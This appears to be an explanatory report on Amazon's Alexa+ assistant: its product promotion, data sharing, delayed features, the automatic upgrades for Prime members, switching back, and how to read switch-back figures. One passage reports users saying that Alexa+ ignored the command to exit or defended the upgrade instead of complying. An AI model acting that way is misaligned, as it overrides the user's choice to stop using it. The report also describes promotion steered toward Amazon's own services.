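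Promotion within a conversation seems more closely tied to the new assistant. The journalist Casey Newton tried Alexa+ on an Echo Show in 2025 and found that it "constantly invites you to spend money with Amazon", Tangermann reports. When Newton asked what Alexa+ could do, it offered to explore Gen Z music trends, which led to a plug for an Amazon Music subscription. Brian tried to build a playlist on SiriusXM and then on iHeartRadio, but Alexa+ couldn't do either and finally suggested Amazon Music.

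David Pogue found that Alexa+ can create playlists only on Amazon Music, so Brian's case may have had a technical cause, and the suggestion was accurate. But Amazon decides which services Alexa+ connects to, and a customer who hears Amazon's own service recommended after two failures could reasonably take that as a sales pitch. Nobody has published a count of how often each assistant promotes something, so the size of any change is unknown.

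Alexa+ changes what Amazon may share with other companies. By default, Amazon doesn't give skill developers a customer's personal information. With Alexa+, it may pass on relevant details from the customer's other activity so that a skill can personalise its service. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music skill for a holiday playlist, and Alexa shares earlier discussions about snorkelling gear and beach destinations. Customers can see and manage certain skills under "Manage Alexa+ Services" in the app. People who dislike targeted adverts may well object to this sharing for the same reason, although it isn't advertising.

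### Features that arrived late

When Early Access began on 31 March 2025, Alexa+ lacked several features that Amazon had presented a month earlier. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus makes an Apple Intelligence-esque debut with numerous missing features* (2025) lists takeaway orders through Grubhub, recognising family members by camera, gift ideas, made-up stories for children, shopping lists with ordering from stores, and chat on the web. Engadget's *Alexa+ is out, but missing a lot of features Amazon demoed* reports that internal Amazon documents obtained by The Washington Post suggested many of the features would take another two months or longer. The stated reason was that they didn't yet meet Amazon's standards for public release.

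Several features took much longer than two months to arrive. Web chat didn't open to everyone in Early Access until January 2026. Grubhub was still missing in autumn 2025 and worked, with some trouble, by the following summer. Amazon now lists hands-free grocery orders and finding the perfect gift among the things Alexa+ can do, but when Pogue asked for presents for a son, it showed gifts for women.

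Customers could upload documents, including legal papers and emails, for Alexa+ to summarise, but couldn't delete them. Anyone who tried got an error message and had to ask Amazon's staff for help. Android Authority reported that Amazon had instructed staff in internal emails to explain that some associated data would remain, and not to promise permanent deletion. Amazon expected to fix the problem within weeks.

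Amazon appears to have added a way to delete attachments, since its FAQs now refer customers to instructions for doing so. But according to the FAQs, deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a document shared in it, so a customer who wants to remove an uploaded tenancy agreement may need to delete the file as well as the chat.

### Voice control of the AUX input

In October 2026, Amazon removed voice control of the AUX input from older Echo speakers. The input, a 3.5 mm socket found on some of these models, can play sound from a record player or another device through the speaker. Amazon emailed customers to tell them that commands such as "Alexa, play from line in" no longer worked.

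*Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the change affects four models released between 2018 and 2020: the second-generation Echo Plus, the third- and fourth-generation Echo, and the first Echo Studio. The AUX socket still works, and owners can switch it between input and output in the Alexa app. *Amazon made the AUX input on older Alexa devices less useful* (Parvez, 2026) described the same situation on 1 November.

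Amazon's message to customers didn't explain why it had removed the voice commands for the AUX input on Echo speakers, as The Verge noted in a report carried by Slashdot's *Alexa Can't Control the AUX Input On Amazon Echo Speakers Anymore* (2026). Amazon told Ars Technica that very few customers used the commands, that it had removed them in the latest software version, and that voice control of Bluetooth devices hadn't changed. Nardi (2026), in *With Latest Update, Alexa Refuses To Pass The Aux*, accepted that few people used the commands but pointed out that this doesn't explain why Amazon needed to remove them. Some commenters suspected that Amazon disliked the AUX input because the company can't track what people play through it. Nardi wasn't fully convinced, and there is no direct evidence for the theory.

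There is also no evidence that Alexa+ caused the change. Neither Amazon's explanation nor the news reports connect the two. Amazon described the removal as part of a software version for particular speakers, eight months after the general launch. None of the four models is on Amazon's list of devices that can't run Alexa+, so Amazon may have decided that the commands weren't worth rebuilding for the new assistant. But that is only a guess, and Amazon could have dropped a little-used function from ageing speakers regardless of which assistant they ran.

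Losing these commands affects a blind owner much as losing Kindle reading does. Someone who could start or stop a record player's sound by voice now has to find the setting in a phone app. Amazon said that very few customers used the commands, but it did not say how many of them relied on voice because other controls were difficult for them.

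## Automatic upgrades and switching back

Many of the owners who lost features had never asked for Alexa+. In the last weeks of Early Access, Amazon began upgrading Prime members' devices automatically, and anyone who preferred the original Alexa had to switch back.

### How the upgrade reached Prime households

On 30 December 2025, the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported complaints about forced upgrades, but Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* puts their start in mid-January. Amazon probably began with a small group and upgraded more people in the new year.

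Amazon told Prime members by email that they got Alexa+ for free and that "we will update the devices registered to this account", according to Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices*. Amazon said the update would take a few minutes and need no action from them, and that they could switch back afterwards by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Vice reports that nearly the same message appeared on Echo devices before the update.

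TechRadar and Android Authority both reported in January that members couldn't decline the upgrade in advance. Someone who wanted to keep the original Alexa had to wait for the upgrade and then reverse it. Ticong (2026), in *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, reported that many Reddit users noticed the change only when the voice or the replies were different, and then looked for a way to switch back. The change could easily surprise the person who uses the speaker most if someone else in the home reads the emails from Amazon.

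The automatic upgrade didn't cover every Prime member. At the February launch, Amazon was still inviting members to say "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+". According to Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, people who join Prime through Alexa get the new assistant automatically, while people who join through another Amazon service have to activate it themselves. Amazon hasn't said how many customers chose Alexa+ and how many received it automatically, which makes its figure for switching back harder to interpret.

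Existing settings and preferences carry over, but some functions do not. In an FAQ that Thurrott quotes, Amazon promised Early Access customers "a curated selection of popular features from the original Alexa", chosen by how much people used them. The losses therefore fall mainly on small groups of users, some of whom may care a great deal about the missing features. Even if those groups were very unhappy, the overall rate of switching back would probably be low.

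The Alexa+ upgrade applies to an individual Amazon account rather than a whole household. In its help page for families who share Prime, Amazon recommends that each adult accept the upgrade from their own account, because Alexa+ doesn't support switching between accounts. If one partner registered the kitchen Echo and the other registered the bedroom one, the two rooms can have different assistants. The couple can upgrade both accounts or move every device to one of them, but they have to factory reset each device they move and set it up again.

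### Why Amazon upgraded people by default

Amazon gave no specific reason in the email or its launch post for upgrading people without asking. It presented Alexa+ as a free addition to Prime and far more capable than the original Alexa. The implied argument is that members were getting a better version of something they already had.

Daniel Rausch came closer to giving a reason in June 2026, on a podcast about automation (Automated's *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (2026)). He said that even devoted users of the original Alexa have to learn what the new one can do and get used to speaking naturally, but that new habits form quickly when something works. He wasn't talking about the automatic upgrade, but his reasoning fits it. People who have spent ten years giving a speaker short commands may never ask for a conversational assistant, but may still like one once they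 have it.

Amazon may also have commercial reasons for upgrading people automatically. EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust* argues that default upgrades speed adoption and reach many users immediately, but often reduce goodwill. The research firm calls Alexa+ Amazon's hub for advertising on connected devices. It was writing for advertisers and cited no statement by Amazon about its motives, so this is an outsider's interpretation. Maintaining two assistants presumably also takes money and engineers' time, so Amazon would have a reason to move people across even without the advertising.

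### How switching back works

Customers can leave Alexa+ by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+." Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* also lists the phrase "End Alexa+" and a web page where Prime members can deactivate the assistant. Prime members lose access immediately, while subscribers without Prime keep it until the end of the billing cycle. Make Tech Easier's *Amazon’s Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members* describes a third method, in which the customer asks to end Alexa+ in the phone app, confirms, and gets an email with a link to upgrade again. Customers can't turn off the free text chat in the app and on the website.

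The spoken command didn't always work. Some Reddit users in Ticong's article said Alexa+ ignored it, and a few said Alexa+ explained or defended the upgrade instead of switching back. Make Tech Easier warned that it might take several tries. If the command went through the language model, the model may have treated a request to switch back as the start of a conversation about Alexa+. Amazon could let this command bypass the model, as it does with "Alexa, stop".

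PiunikaWeb reported that switching back to the original Alexa takes a separate command for each device, but Make Tech Easier said one command switches back every device on the account. Make Tech Easier is more likely to be right, since Amazon upgrades accounts rather than single speakers. According to Amazon, other members of the household can deactivate Alexa+ without affecting the main account holder's subscription.

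Switching back doesn't restore everything. Amazon leaves Follow Up Mode on, so owners who don't want it have to turn it off. Some people also reported more promotion. Android Authority reported that one user said they were "flooded by ads" after going back, and returned to Alexa+ to escape them. Another claimed that setting the device to Canadian English stopped the ads. Storyboard18, a marketing news site, mentions repeated messages encouraging people to rejoin. These are only a few users' accounts, but they suggest that a count of people who switched back might miss households that left and then returned to Alexa+.

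Owners who dislike only the voice can stay on Alexa+ and choose another. Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses* suggests "Feminine 2", the voice that Holger Fiallo tried and disliked. Rausch said on the podcast that Alexa+ offers early on to change its voice, because a "small but vocal subset of customers" wants the old one. He was talking about the voice, so his remark can't be used to estimate how many people leave Alexa+.

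Alexa+ users in the United States could probably still switch back to the original Alexa in late 2026. At the February launch, TechRadar expected the option to disappear eventually but gave no date. In May, Amazon's help site still had instructions for switching back. In November, Martin Thalberg of mobiFlip described turning Alexa+ off in Germany. This is weaker evidence for American users because Amazon introduced Alexa+ later in Germany and might keep the option open longer there.

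### Objections to the missing choice

Some people objected to being upgraded to Alexa+ automatically, whatever they thought of the assistant. Ticong judged this the strongest complaint on Reddit, ahead of price and performance, and found that users wanted to be able to refuse the upgrade, not just reverse it. "It's all the non-consent that’s bothering me right now," wrote one user quoted by TechRadar. Another told Amazon to "stop shoving it down my throat". EMARKETER, citing PCMag, also mentions people who felt the new assistant was monitoring them.

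In Amazon's defence, the upgrade was free and users could reverse it with one spoken sentence. Amazon was less generous in 2024, when, as EMARKETER recalls, it put adverts in Prime Video by default and charged American members $2.99 a month to remove them. But Alexa+ users had to know the sentence, and the command had to work on their speaker. People who never wanted the change still had to make the effort to undo it. Amazon could have put a "not now" button in the email, though fewer people would then have upgraded.

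Ticong points out that other companies also turn AI features on by default, such as Google's AI summaries above search results. People can scroll past those summaries, but an upgraded Echo uses the new assistant for every request, even setting a timer.

The complaints about quality were familiar ones, including slow replies, lights that stopped responding and failed requests for Christmas songs. Some people also object to being upgraded without a choice, which is a separate problem, and solving one wouldn't solve the other. But the two may reinforce each other, because someone who chose an upgrade will probably forgive a bad first week more readily than someone who didn't.

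### The share who switch back

Rausch told Perez, for an article on the February launch, that the share of customers who switch back is in the low single digits, which presumably means between 1% and 4%.

At that point the automatic upgrades had been running for little more than a month, but Early Access had been open for ten months. Many of the customers counted had therefore asked for Alexa+ and were less likely to leave. Suppose 30 million people had it, 25 million by choice and 5 million through an automatic upgrade. If 1% of those who chose it and 10% of those upgraded automatically left, the total would be 750,000 people, or 2.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the overall rate could be in the low single digits even if the rate was much higher among the people most likely to object. Amazon could settle this by publishing a separate rate for customers it upgraded automatically,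 measured six months after the upgrade.

Even that rate would measure tolerance better than satisfaction. Many people who stay do prefer Alexa+. Others missed the email and don't know the command, or tried it without success. Some will have concluded that the original Alexa won't last and decided to get used to its replacement now. Others talk to the speaker less or stop, and an Echo that nobody speaks to after the upgrade still counts as one that hasn't gone back. Schmid, who gives no numbers, lists loss of interest, disappointing performance and privacy among the reasons people abandon Alexa devices, and says some have replaced Alexa with ChatGPT on their Amazon hardware.

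Customers can choose a personality for Alexa+, from brief to sassy, and Rausch told Automated that the best measure of a smaller feature like this is "stickiness". More than 90% keep the style they pick. That is fairly good evidence that they like it, because they chose it from several alternatives. Staying with Alexa+ after an automatic upgrade is weaker evidence, even if Amazon emails customers the command for switching back, because they didn't choose the upgrade.

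Only a few per cent of owners switched back, which is evidence against the harshest view of Alexa+. Switching back usually takes one spoken sentence, and Amazon told people what to say. If most owners had found the assistant unbearable, far more would have switched back, even though some didn't know the command.

### What the Reddit threads can show

There can be many angry posts even if the rate of switching back is low, since two per cent of 20 million customers is 400,000 people.

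Much of the press coverage also draws on the same few sources. TechRadar and Thurrott both credit The Verge for their reports on the upgrade, and EMARKETER relied on PCMag. Several articles can therefore be based on a few Reddit threads, and five articles reporting the same complaint aren't necessarily five independent pieces of evidence.

The threads are good evidence that a fault exists. Users complained that Alexa+ couldn't read Kindle books aloud, and Amazon's help page confirms it. Their reports of slow replies match what reviewers found in their own homes. Forums also show what makes people angry, which tests can miss. For example, a reviewer who borrows an Echo from Amazon to try Alexa+ won't experience an upgrade they didn't ask for.

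The threads can't show how common any of this is. Suppose 90% of 100,000 owners were satisfied. If one in 1,000 satisfied owners wrote a post, compared with one in 100 dissatisfied owners, the forum would get 90 favourable posts and 100 hostile ones. Opinion would look almost evenly divided even though most owners were satisfied. TechRadar reported that some Reddit users made a similar point and blamed the site's negativity bias.

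The same article quotes people who praised the change. One started a thread by asking, "Am I the only person on the planet that actually likes Alexa+?" Another user, who loved the upgrade, said they could "finally get answers to questions", and a third called Alexa+ an awesome assistant in an art studio. A fourth had a recipe for German pancakes on the screen and asked how much flour it needed, how many eggs, and which ingredients were left, and Alexa+ handled every question. Others were more patient than pleased and expected the developers to fix the bugs.

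These users also chose to post, so their praise is no better as a measure of general opinion. It does show that some people find the conversational features useful in ordinary kitchens and workshops, not only in Amazon's demonstrations.

### Surveys and app-store ratings

Press reports on the automatic upgrade cite neither a representative survey of owners nor app-store ratings from before and after it. Amazon hasn't released its own figures on satisfaction with the upgrade.

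A survey of the general public could show whether a clear majority of Alexa users are satisfied. EMARKETER forecast that 22.7% of the US population would use Alexa in 2026, so a random sample of 1,000 Americans would include about 227 users, and their answers would have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points. That is far too few users to measure switching back, since a rate of 2.5% would come to about six people. The survey would also have to include former users, or it would miss those who had unplugged the speaker.

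App-store ratings would be easier to collect but harder to interpret. People rate the Alexa app for its menus, shopping list and device setup as well as for the assistant. The overall average also changes slowly because it includes years of older ratings. If an app has a million ratings averaging 4.5 stars and then gets 50,000 averaging two, its score falls only to about 4.4. It would be better to compare ratings left in the three months before the automatic upgrades with those left in the three months after. A sharp fall would probably mean that something had annoyed the people who rate apps, but researchers would need to read the written reviews to tell whether it was the assistant or the automatic upgrade.
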